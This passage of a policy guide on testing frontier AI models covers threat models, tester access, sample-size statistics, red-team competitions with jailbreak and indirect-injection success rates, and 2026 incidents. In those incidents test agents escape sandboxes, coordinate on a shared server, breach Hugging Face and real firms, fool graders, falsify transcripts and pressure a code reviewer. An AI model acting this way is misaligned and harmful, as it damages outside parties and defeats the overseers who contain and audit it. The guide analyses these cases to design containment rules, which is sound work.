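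Some critics doubt that the scheme is voluntary in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls it voluntary "in name only", and De Mooy thinks laboratories have probably concluded that resisting would be worse for them than complying. Still, the order gives no agency a legal right to test a model.

On 29 September, six companies signed a second voluntary scheme, a one-page White House accord. It commits them to internal controls, audits and third-party evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). They have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

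### Which harms to test

A useful test starts with a threat model, an account of who might cause harm, what skills and money they have, and which steps they would have to complete. Testers can then concentrate on the steps where people usually fail. If a criminal gang can already write a convincing email but can't move from one infected computer to the rest of a hospital's network, testing the model's ability to write emails would add little.

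The threat model also determines how hard the testers should try. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the Code's chapter, requires in its appendix on evaluations that signatories at least match the elicitation abilities of the people in the threat model. If the gang could fine-tune the model and make a thousand attempts, a tester who types in ten questions has not tested that threat.

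The Code names four risks that every signatory must examine:

- attacks or accidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, for instance to public health or fundamental rights, and write scenarios for each one they find.

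A fixed list of subjects lets an authority compare models and prevents developers from leaving out an awkward one. But testers who only follow the list will miss abilities that nobody expected, which is why the Code adds open-ended testing. Executive Order 14409 has the narrowest scope. It covers only cyber, so a model that scored badly on hacking and very well on pathogens would not be a covered frontier model.

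Secrecy also complicates weapons-related tests. A developer's staff may not know which facts about nuclear weapons are sensitive, and the officials who do know can't tell them. The Code allows proxy evaluations, such as questions of similar difficulty on an unclassified subject. A government tester with clearance can ask about the classified subject directly.

### When to test

Testing during training gives the earliest warning, and it shows a company whether a partly trained model is already worth stealing. The Code requires light, often automated tests at trigger points that the company chooses, such as a set amount of training compute. A company might test each time training compute doubles, which means four tests between 10^24 and 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. These tests will tend to underestimate the finished model's abilities, since the partly trained model has not yet had the post-training that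 teaches it to use them.

The next time to test is before employees start using the model. A company may use a new model for months to write code, with access to the company's servers. The main danger at that stage is that the model gets around the company's controls, which filters designed for the public do nothing to prevent. The Code requires a full assessment "at least before placing the model on the market", so a company could rely on lighter tests throughout internal use. A legislator who worries about loss of control should require a full test of that risk before the model gets access to important systems.

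Tests just before release are the most informative because the model is complete, but they are also the most rushed. The results apply only to the version tested, so the company should either freeze the model before testing or repeat the relevant tests on the final version.

A released model can become more capable when it gets new tools, further post-training or more inference compute. If a company deliberately makes such a change and it materially affects the risk, the Code requires a new full assessment before customers get the changed version. Companies must also update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model's abilities and behaviour haven't changed, or if a more capable model will replace it within a month.

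### Who tests

The developer's staff know the model best and can start testing without a contract or a security check. But their employer wants to release the model, and a tester who finds a serious problem may delay the work of hundreds of colleagues. A paid contractor is somewhat more independent but hopes for more work from the company.

Government testers don't depend on the developer for income, and some have access to classified information, but they do depend on politics. The US centre for model testing, part of the Commerce Department, recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), its annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.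 Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House.

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends that Congress give this centre the lead role in evaluation, which intelligence and cyber-defence agencies now hold. A civilian centre could cover more than hacking and publish more of its work, but it would first need more money and protection from interference.

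Outside evaluators can be both expert and independent of the developer and the government, but in a voluntary system the developer controls their access. The Associated Press notes that the large companies can limit what these evaluators see or stop using them.

The Code requires both internal and external testing. It suggests qualifications for the evaluation team, such as a doctorate, three years' work in the field, or having designed a widely used test. One of two exemptions lets a company forgo outside evaluators for a particular risk if its model is at least as safe as a reference model that has already passed a full assessment or was on the market before the Code appeared. The company must know the reference model well, so it will usually be one of the company's own.

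A company may also go without outside evaluators if it looked early and found nobody qualified, for instance after a public call that was open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A company could abuse this exception by offering terms that no serious evaluator would accept. However, it must justify the absence of outside evaluators in its report, so the EU's AI Office can ask to see what it offered.

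A legislature could make evaluators more independent by having the authority choose them and bill the developer. Evaluators would then have less reason to please the developer, though they might try to please the authority instead. The authority would also need to know which evaluators are competent, which is the purpose of accreditation.

### What access testers get

Black-box access, the most limited kind, lets a tester send the model inputs and see its outputs. White-box access also includes the model's weights and internal calculations.

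| Access | What testers gain | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What a customer or a jailbreaker could get | Little beyond ordinary use |
| Version without safeguards | The abilities behind the refusals | Misuse by a tester, or by someone who steals a login |
| Reasoning records | Signs that the model recognised the test | Competitors could train on them |
| Fine-tuning | How easily someone could retrain the model for harm | Creates a more dangerous version |
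| Weights and internal calculations | Systematic attacks and inspection of the model's workings | Theft of the model |
| Training data and past test results | Clues about where to look | Loss of trade secrets |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that most audits of leading models have given testers too little access. A tester can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so harmless outputs from those are weak evidence about the rest. A black-box tester also can't study the parts of a system separately, so when a request fails, they may not be able to tell whether the model lacks the ability or a filter blocked the answer.

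White-box access allows stronger attacks than black-box testing, which *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) compares to doing biology without a microscope. A tester with the weights can calculate gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the output, and use them to search systematically for a jailbreak instead of guessing at wordings. The tester can also fine-tune the model, which can bring out abilities that it has learned to hide or refuse to use. Casper, Ezell and colleagues also want auditors to see documents, code and the developer's internal findings, so that they can aim their tests at likely weaknesses.

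The argument for deeper access is strongest when a test finds nothing. If a tester gets detailed help with a weapon through the public interface, they need no further access to show that the model is unsafe. If the tester fails, there could be many explanations, and deeper access rules out some of them.

Security is the main objection to giving outside evaluators copies of the weights. Each extra copy gives thieves another target, and an evaluator with twenty employees is unlikely to have the defences of a large laboratory. Testers could also learn design secrets and later work for a competitor.

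Casper, Ezell and colleagues reply that testers can do white-box work without receiving a copy of the weights. The developer can keep the model on its own servers and let testers request gradients or run fine-tuning through an interface. Testers can also work at a secure site on the developer's machines, under contracts that penalise leaks. These arrangements remove much of the risk of theft, but they take engineering time and leave the developer in control of the equipment.

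Another objection is that white-box attacks exaggerate some threats, because ordinary customers of a closed model never see its gradients. A successful white-box attack is indeed weak evidence of how often customers will break the safeguards, but it is relevant if a foreign intelligence service might steal the weights. Neither objection is strong when the developer plans to publish the model's weights, since everyone will soon have white-box access.

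The Code requires "adequate" access, including, as appropriate, to internal calculations, reasoning records and the version with the fewest safeguards. The words "as appropriate" could let a reluctant company refuse some of this access. A regulator could limit such refusals by setting a default, such as access to the reasoning records and the version with the fewest safeguards for every test of dangerous ability, and requiring written reasons for anything less.

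The Code also forbids companies from storing or analysing outside evaluators' test runs without the evaluators' permission. Otherwise a company could block the exact prompts the evaluators used and leave the underlying weakness in place. But this also means the company can't see whether a tester is misusing a model that has no safeguards. One solution would be for a third party to hold encrypted logs and open them only if there is evidence of misuse.

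### How much time and money

The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most risks and methods, including time to design the tests, fix faults in them and analyse the results. Some outside evaluators have had less than a week before release, and others have had no access until afterwards. Executive Order 14409's limit of 30 days contains about 21 business days, so the longest period in the American framework is roughly the Code's minimum.

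The Code requires adequate staff, compute and engineering support but does not specify a budget. These resources are required partly so that someone can notice when a software bug or a model's refusal has lowered a score.

Computation is usually a small part of the cost. Suppose testers make 100,000 attempts at various tasks with Alder's invented model, which has 150 billion active parameters, and each attempt uses 20,000 tokens:

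2 × (150 × 10^9) × (100,000 × 20,000) = 6 × 10^20 FLOP

Alder used about 26,000 times as much compute to train the model as the tests would require. At Heim and Koessler's price for H100 chips, the tests would cost about $3,000, even if the chips ran at a tenth of full speed.

Paying people to review the runs costs far more. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher quoted by the Associated Press, explains that an AI agent can appear to succeed in a test despite making a huge mistake along the way, so somebody has to examine every step. If reading the record of one run takes 20 minutes, 600 runs take 200 hours, or 25 eight-hour days.

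Suppose eight outside testers cost $1,500 a day each and six employees cost $1,000 a day each. Twenty days of work then cost $360,000, and a $140,000 uplift study brings the total to about $500,000. That is around 5% of what Alder paid for the chips in its training run, but less than 0.5% of the chip cost of Kestrel's run of 2 × 10^26 operations.

CAISSI's entire budget would pay for 20 exercises of this size a year. Kumar and Manning's forecast implies about 32 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2026 and about 17 above 10^26. A government would need a much larger budget to test every model above the lower threshold itself. Alternatively, it could test a few and make developers pay for the rest.

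The chairs who led the work on this chapter of the Code assumed it would apply to between 5 and 15 providers, and did not have companies like Alder in mind. In a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's copy, they warned that 10^25 FLOP might soon fail to single out the most advanced models. They suggested raising the figure, adding measures of capability, or giving developers a quick way to contest the classification. Until the Commission makes one of these changes, small and medium-sized companies still have to test their models, though they can write shorter reports and ask the AI Office for help.

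### Protecting outside testers

Some people who find flaws in AI models are academics or hobbyists with ordinary accounts and no contract with the developer. Their work often looks like misuse. A researcher who studies jailbreaks has to attempt them, which usually breaks the developer's terms of service.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, argue that fear of lawsuits and account bans discourages this research. Some companies run access programmes for researchers, but the company chooses who takes part and may prefer friendly ones. Longpre and colleagues propose two commitments:

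- A legal safe harbour, under which the company promises not to sue people who do safety research in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing vulnerabilities.
- A technical safe harbour, which protects their accounts from suspension. Companies could let universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers, and give anyone they suspend a transparent appeal.

Criminals might claim to be researchers. This is a minor problem for the legal commitment, which protects only people acting in good faith, and the threat of a civil lawsuit probably wasn't deterring criminals. The technical commitment is riskier because suspending accounts is one of a company's main defences against misuse, so the quality of the vetting matters a great deal. Neither commitment would bind prosecutors, so a legislature would have to change the law on computer misuse to protect researchers fully.

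The Code adopts part of this idea. After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its reasoning records, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They must not retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not using their access to endanger the public. A company can normally delay publication of an evaluator's findings by at most 30 business days. But companies select these evaluators using criteria they write and publish themselves. Researchers who are turned down or never applied, the people Longpre and colleagues most wanted to help, get no clear protection.

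### What to write down

A statement that a model passed its tests is almost useless to an official unless it comes with details of which version the testers used, what access they had, how hard they tried and what counted as a pass. Without these details, nobody can tell whether the model passed because it is safe or because the test was weak.

Under the Code, a signatory records this in a Model Report and sends it to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The AI Office can let a company acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version without delay. The report includes:

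- all results relevant to the systemic risks, with the methods of scoring and elicitation
- comparisons with human performance, where they exist
- the access, time and other resources that each team of testers had
- at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- any available reports from outside evaluators, who keep control over publishing their findings.

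The random examples stop a company from showing only its best results, and they let an official see whether the questions were sensible. Five examples are too few to reliably reveal a rare failure. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a hundred attempts, there is a 95% chance that none of the five will contain one. The AI Office can ask for more examples.

The full record of a red-team test of a model's weapons knowledge could help somebody build a weapon. Authorities can keep two versions, one with the complete transcripts for officials who need them and a public one that describes the method and the overall result.

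### A test plan for Alder's model

Alder's model used 1.56 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the EU threshold. Alder plans to sell access to it in Europe and keep the weights private. It notified the Commission on 24 January, so under the Code it must finalize its safety framework within four weeks, by 21 February, and at least two weeks before release. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has published an example framework based on the Code that Alder can adapt for free.

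| Item | Alder's plan |
|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Threat: two people with some university biology and $50,000. Expert red team, and an uplift study in which 40 novices attempt harmless stand-in tasks |
| Cyber offence | Threat: a five-person gang attacking a regional hospital. The model attacks a copy of a hospital network |
| Loss of control | Threat: the model, working as a coding agent inside Alder, switches off its monitoring. Staged tasks that give it the chance, with a review of its reasoning |
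| Harmful manipulation | Threat: a group that runs thousands of tailored conversations before an election. Trial with consenting adults on harmless topics |
| Open-ended testing | Outside testers spend 4 of their 20 days on anything they choose |
| Versions | Ability tests use a version trained not to refuse. Safeguard tests use the release version with every filter on |
| During training | Light tests at each doubling of compute; full loss-of-control test before staff use the model as an agent |
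| 16 weeks before release | Public call for outside testers opens for 20 business days |
| 12 weeks before | Contracts and security checks |
| 8 weeks before | Alder freezes the model, and 20 business days of testing begin |
| 4 weeks before | Repairs, then new tests of whatever changed |
| 2 weeks before | Testers give their findings to Alder's board |
| Testers | Six employees who don't report to the product team; eight outsiders from two organisations |
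| Access for outsiders | Both versions, reasoning records, and fine-tuning on Alder's servers; gradients at a secure site; past test results |
| Budget | $500,000, with fees that don't depend on the findings |
| Containment | No connection to the internet, a person who can stop any run, and a named contact at the AI Office |
| Records | Full logs, held by a third party for the outsiders' runs; Model Report ready by release day |

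The containment row matters because agents have broken out of test environments. Alder can take the details from ten voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and the US cyber-defence agency issued in October 2026 for incidents during training and evaluation. The practices include watching for unexpected activity and confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

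Alder has to advertise for testers while the model is still in training. If it waited until training ended, the public call and the contracts would delay outside testing by eight weeks, and its managers would be tempted to claim they couldn't find any testers.

The schedule is tightest in the two weeks between the end of testing and the report to the board. Alder could adjust a filter and check it again in that time but could not retrain the model, so a serious finding would delay the release. The manipulation trial is the weakest of the tests, since people may be easier or harder to persuade about a harmless topic than about an election, and Alder can't ethically find out by running a real campaign.

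## Running the tests and judging the evidence

Alder's plan specifies who will test its model, when, and with what access. The value of the results depends on how the testers set the pass mark, how hard they try, and how they score the answers.

### The test cycle

Before sending the first prompt, the testers write down what counts as a pass. For its biological safeguards, Alder might require that at most 1 in 100 attempts to get real help with a weapon from the model succeeds. If Alder chose the figure after seeing the results, it could choose one that the model already meets.

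The testers then measure the abilities of the version trained not to refuse. They give it suitable tools, plenty of time and repeated tries, and keep improving the set-up until the score stops rising.

Next, testers attack the release version, using people, who are better at inventing new approaches, and software, which is better at trying thousands of variations. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a session at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) that used both. A chatbot refused to explain how to make something lethal at home, so the team had a program send it thousands of prompts until it gave a full recipe.

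Someone must then decide which answers count as successes. In large exercises, an AI model often marks every answer first, and people settle the disputed cases.

The developer gets the successful attacks and repairs the weaknesses behind them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits government testers with materially improving the security of the company's systems. Companies have reason to praise their partners, but engineers can clearly do more with a working attack than with a score.

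After the repair, the testers try new attacks, because repeating only the six that worked would show only whether Alder has blocked those six. Repeated testing can also produce a false pass. Suppose the model passes if 300 attempts all fail, and each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding. The model then has about a 5% chance of passing by luck. If Alder makes five useless repairs and tests after each one, the chance of at least one pass rises to about 22%. The test record should therefore include every round.

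### What a clean result proves

Suppose the testers make n attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt independently has a chance p of success, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that brings this down to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, testers would see no failures in n trials less than 5% of the time.

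The table shows what this means for an attacker who makes 100 attempts. The last column assumes that a person reads every record at 20 minutes each, the figure used for Alder's budget.

| Clean attempts | Success rate the result still allows | Attacker's chance over 100 attempts at that rate | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | Almost 100% | 10 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 63% | 100 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 1,000 hours |
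| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 10,000 hours |

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 63% (1 − 0.99^100). A regulator can also start from the risk it will accept and calculate how many tests are needed. To show with 95% confidence that someone with 100 attempts has at most a 5% chance of success, testers need about 5,850 attempts without a success.

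A few successes raise the bound only slightly. One success in 300 attempts allows a true rate of up to 1.6%, and two allow 2.1%. A rule that demands a perfect score therefore gains little in certainty over one that tolerates a single success, and it gives testers a reason to look away from borderline answers. (For a weapon recipe, of course, the developer has to repair even one success.)

### Attackers who learn

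All these figures assume that attempts are independent, but testers' attempts are not, and criminals' are even less so. If Alder's 300 attempts consist of 10 ideas, each in 30 slightly different wordings that succeed or fail together, they provide about as much evidence as 10 attempts. The upper bound then rises from 1% to 26%.

A real attacker also learns from each refusal and reads what other attackers have found. The first success may take 1,000 attempts, but the same method may then work nearly every time for anyone who has it. Dependence between attempts can also favour the defender. If a model's failures all concern one subject, an attacker who asks about another may fail all 100 times. The 63% figure is therefore a useful warning about small percentages, but it doesn't reliably predict what any particular attacker will achieve.

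Measuring effort avoids part of this problem, because expert testers learn as they go. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that the time AISI's testers took to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, rose roughly 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours. The testers still found a way past every system they examined. In May 2026, The Star reported that they had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The need for that much expert work would deter casual misuse but not a criminal gang.

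### A public competition and its numbers

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes the largest public test of AI agents at the time, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models from eight developers for a share of $171,800 in prizes, without knowing which model they were attacking. Each model acted as an agent with simulated tools in one of 44 scenarios, such as handling medical records, and the players tried to make it leak data, take a forbidden action or otherwise break its instructions. An AI judge scored the attempts quickly, and players could appeal to human experts from AISI.

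They made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000, or about 3.4%, succeeded. Zou and colleagues also give an average success rate of 12.7%, which is higher because their formula divides successes by user sessions instead of attempts. Anyone comparing success rates from two tests should first check their denominators.

The average also combines types of attack with very different success rates. Direct requests to the agent succeeded 5.7% of the time, while indirect attacks, which hide instructions in material the agent reads as it works, succeeded 27.1% of the time. A tester who only chats with a model would miss the indirect attacks, to which most agents are more vulnerable.

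Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models. After one attempt, the models had broken the rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, and within 10 to 100 attempts most had done so in nearly all of them. These figures overstate what an average attacker would achieve, because the attacks had already worked on at least one model. But the attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition, so attackers could prepare them on one company's model and use them on another's.

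Across all the models in the competition, size and ability had little connection with resistance to attack. GPT-4.5, for example, was about ten times larger than GPT-4o but not correspondingly harder to break. Training compute may help an authority decide which models to test, but it does not predict how well their safeguards will hold. All these models are now at least a year and a half old, so their individual rates are weak evidence about current products.

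A smaller exercise suggests that layered defences can help. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest in September 2025 with 217 active players and 11 challenges. About 98% of the players beat the introductory task, but only 34% beat the last one, which had several defences in sequence. Still, 34% is more than 70 people, and one successful attacker is enough to leak a company's secrets.

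AISI's tests of 2026 models also cover what agents do when nobody is attacking them. In September, AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unrequested supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people install) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Readers need the rates and the number of runs to judge such a comparison. A rate of 30%, for example, could mean 6 runs out of 20, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 54%.

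### How a test can mislead

Weak elicitation makes a model look less able than it is. AISI found that raising an agent's compute budget changes its measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve and the apparent speed of progress. An official can spot the problem by asking for scores at several budgets. If the model solves 20% of the tasks with one budget, 30% with twice as much and 40% with four times as much, its score is still rising, so 40% is only a minimum estimate of its ability.

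Narrow scope is harder to see in the results, because they cover only the tests that were run. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that the field concentrates too much on technical flaws in models, whereas red teaming began as a way of questioning a whole plan. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's testers, drawing on their own work, similarly recommend imitating real attacks on complete systems, including the software around the model. An official can check for gaps by comparing the test list with each step in the threat model and asking who tested that step.

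Graders miss some successful attacks and flag some harmless answers. Suppose an AI grader misses a fifth of the successful attacks. Then 300 apparently clean attempts provide only as much evidence as 240, and the upper bound on the success rate rises from 1% to 1.25%. When real successes are rare, false alarms can outnumber them. If 10 of 10,000 answers are dangerous, and the grader catches 9 of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones, it will report about 109 successes, of which 100 are errors. People should therefore check a random sample of both the answers the grader passed and those it flagged.

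Agents can also inflate their scores by cheating. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. For instance, an agent might look up the answer instead of breaking into the target. Its score would then overstate its hacking skill, though the cheating may itself be a worrying ability. Evaluators have to read the record of the run to tell whether the agent cheated.

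The test records themselves may be wrong. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, investigators from two research groups examined about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI's tests. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated, for example by making it appear that they had run a different command. OpenAI's technical report says that none of the manipulation OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders and monitors used. The two accounts may concern different sets of logs, but an auditor should still ask for records that the agent could not alter.

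### When a model recognises a test

Bengio and colleagues warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and there is now more evidence for this. In April 2026, AISI placed an agent in one of its sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments for running untrusted software. Despite some countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of the human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research.

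The usual fear is that a model will behave well during a test and badly after release, but a model that mistakes real systems for a test is dangerous too. During a hacking exercise, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems while its output repeatedly described them as simulated.

It is hard to establish whether a model's stated belief explains its behaviour. In its later assessment of the incident, Anthropic tested this partly by replaying the run from various points with altered evidence. When researchers made the environment look more real, the model acknowledged a greater possibility of harm but usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same outputs one at a time without the earlier context, were much more likely to identify the system as real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards finishing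 the task.

Replays of this kind are the best check on test recognition that evaluators now have. Evaluators can also search a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model does not always write down what influences its answer. Simulated repeats are also limited because a model may recognize the simulation. In one based on the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did this only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so nobody knows how well the 30% predicts their behavior on the real internet.

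### Security theatre

Red teaming can go wrong in so many ways that a company can hold an impressive exercise that proves very little. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed recent industry cases and existing research, and found that practice varied so much in scope, structure and criteria that it was unclear what red teaming meant or what part it could play in regulation. They thought it valuable as a broad idea, but warned that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to security theatre, meaning visible precautions that reassure people without protecting them. To make exercises more rigorous, they drew up a bank of questions for organisers to answer.

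The criticism applies to a law that requires "red teaming" without specifying what that involves. An exercise like the introductory task that 98% of contest players beat would literally be adversarial testing, and so would four weeks of expert attacks on every version of a model.

Standards have improved since 2024. The EU's Code of Practice sets minimum testing times and specifies what a report must contain. AISI published principles for evaluating safeguards in February 2025 and a protocol for elicitation experiments that July. The international network of government testing bodies met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on best practice, and it still listed open questions alongside its points of agreement. Most of this is advice, apart from the Code, which companies can use to show compliance with the AI Act. An official who reads a test report still has to judge whether the pass mark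 was high enough.

### How tests reached real systems in 2026

Testers who want to measure a model's full hacking ability switch off its filters, give it a difficult target and let it keep trying for hours. In 2026 this led agents to attack organisations that had nothing to do with the tests.

The largest case involved ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes with no direct internet access, but the agents fetched the software packages they needed from a server that many runs shared. OpenAI's report traces the escape to that server. Agents began leaving notes for one another on it in May, and by late June they had taken control of it. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised that the run did not need to stop. The server failed on 4 July, OpenAI repaired the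 weaknesses it had found, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

Within two days, agents found another flaw in the server and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. They ran code on 41 of its production machines and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI did not connect its tests to the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

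METR counts about 1,200 agents on the improvised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had been given tasks that were impossible because of a mistake, and they worked together to find a general way to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI's report describes agents looking for solutions online, whereas METR concludes that they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The agents expected the scorer to check whether they had broken in by the intended method. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have submitted a false solution and passed.

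Two METR staff and one researcher from Redwood Research spent only six days at OpenAI for METR's inquiry. They had to leave much of the reading to unreliable AI agents, and they let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report. But they did obtain more data when they asked for it, and they state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report mentions it.

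OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found that models had broken into three organisations across six runs. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the models connected to the internet, although their prompts said they had no access. In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed within about an hour. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

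Anthropic at first saw these incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It withdrew that judgement after the fuller assessment, which called the models reckless. The assessment also found that the research model had probably stopped by luck, since it continued its attack in most replays. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. A much wider search then found no others as severe. Rep. Casar's office, in a letter that still dated the earliest incident to April, complained that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

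Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, by the 3/n rule, a tester would need around 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such event, so it is less surprising that Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning. Many of the runs in the review probably had no open connection, so the rate among those that did must be higher.

AISI's own experience suggests that it can be much higher. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cyber exercise with seven models, in which AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to pressure the code's reviewer, who rejected the code. The 10 runs were not independent, because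 one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

AISI found no resulting harm and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert on 28 July. But the behaviour had started on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's public warning. The alert came from general network security because AISI had no live monitoring of the test itself.

### What containment a mandate must require

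A law that requires companies to measure dangerous abilities also requires them to run dangerous models with their filters off, so it should set conditions for those tests. The conditions in the table come mainly from changes that OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic have made since the summer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks outside organisations to commit to a similar list if they test the company's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards.

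| What went wrong | What a mandate should require |
|---|---|
| Testers thought the internet was closed and it was open | No internet by default, and a check of the sandbox before every evaluation |
| A shared server gave agents a route out and a way to communicate | Separate services for separate runs, and at least two independent network barriers |
| Agents with impossible tasks looked for other ways to succeed | Proof that each task has a solution within its limits |
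| Prompts did not say which systems were off limits | A list of permitted targets and actions in every prompt |
| Staff found out late, or saw an alert and let the run continue | Live monitoring that can stop a run, and a deadline for staff to explain an alert |
| Agents falsified parts of their transcripts | Logs that the agent cannot reach |
| Attacks went unnoticed for months | Prompt review of all records, and notice to the authority and the victims |

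No single requirement in the table would have been enough. Alder's plan already forbids an internet connection and names a person who can stop any run. Those rules, with a proper check, would have prevented Anthropic's incidents. They might not have prevented OpenAI's, because its agents had no direct connection either, and the staff who could have stopped the June run decided not to.

The requirement about solvable tasks has some of the best evidence behind it. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model has ever solved. OpenAI found that these unsolved tasks accounted for 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. In some of AISI's runs, however, agents misbehaved even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly, so checking that tasks are solvable reduces the risk of misbehavior but doesn't eliminate it.

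The wording of prompts matters for a similar reason. Anthropic now tells testers to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". If the second sentence turns out to be false, the model has a reason to treat everything it finds as part of the test.

Monitors need to watch actions and network traffic as well as a model's written reasoning. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read the reasoning after a run, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they relied on the model's mistaken claim that everything was simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. Both companies were testing their systems on known attacks, which are easier to catch than new ones.

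Strict isolation makes a test less realistic. A human attacker has the internet, and an agent without it may fail at something it could do after release. Testers can partly compensate by providing offline copies of the tools and documents that an attacker would use. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access each time instead of allowing it by default, and is building controls that permit only certain connections. A mandate could set the same limits and require testers to report any abilities that the restrictions may have hidden.

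Containment rules should also apply from the first test of a dangerous ability. Rules tied to testing before release would not have covered the model that drove the attack on Hugging Face, an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The rules should bind contractors and government laboratories as well as developers, since Irregular, a contractor, built the environments in Anthropic's incidents and AISI, a government body, ran its own.

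When containment fails, an independent party should investigate why. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes address the cause. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months, with a narrower one first to establish basic facts. Anthropic has agreed to an eight-week investigation by METR, which both sides can extend, and will let its employees share confidential information. A mandate could make such access compulsory instead of leaving it to the developer's discretion after an incident.

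## Acting on the results

After a bad red-team result, a developer can repair the model and test it again, report the problem to an authority, limit who gets access, delay the release or abandon it. A better filter may fix a weak safeguard within days. Training a dangerous ability out of a model is harder, so the developer may offer the model only to vetted customers. This restriction works only while the weights stay private, because nobody can recall published weights.

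### What the developer decides

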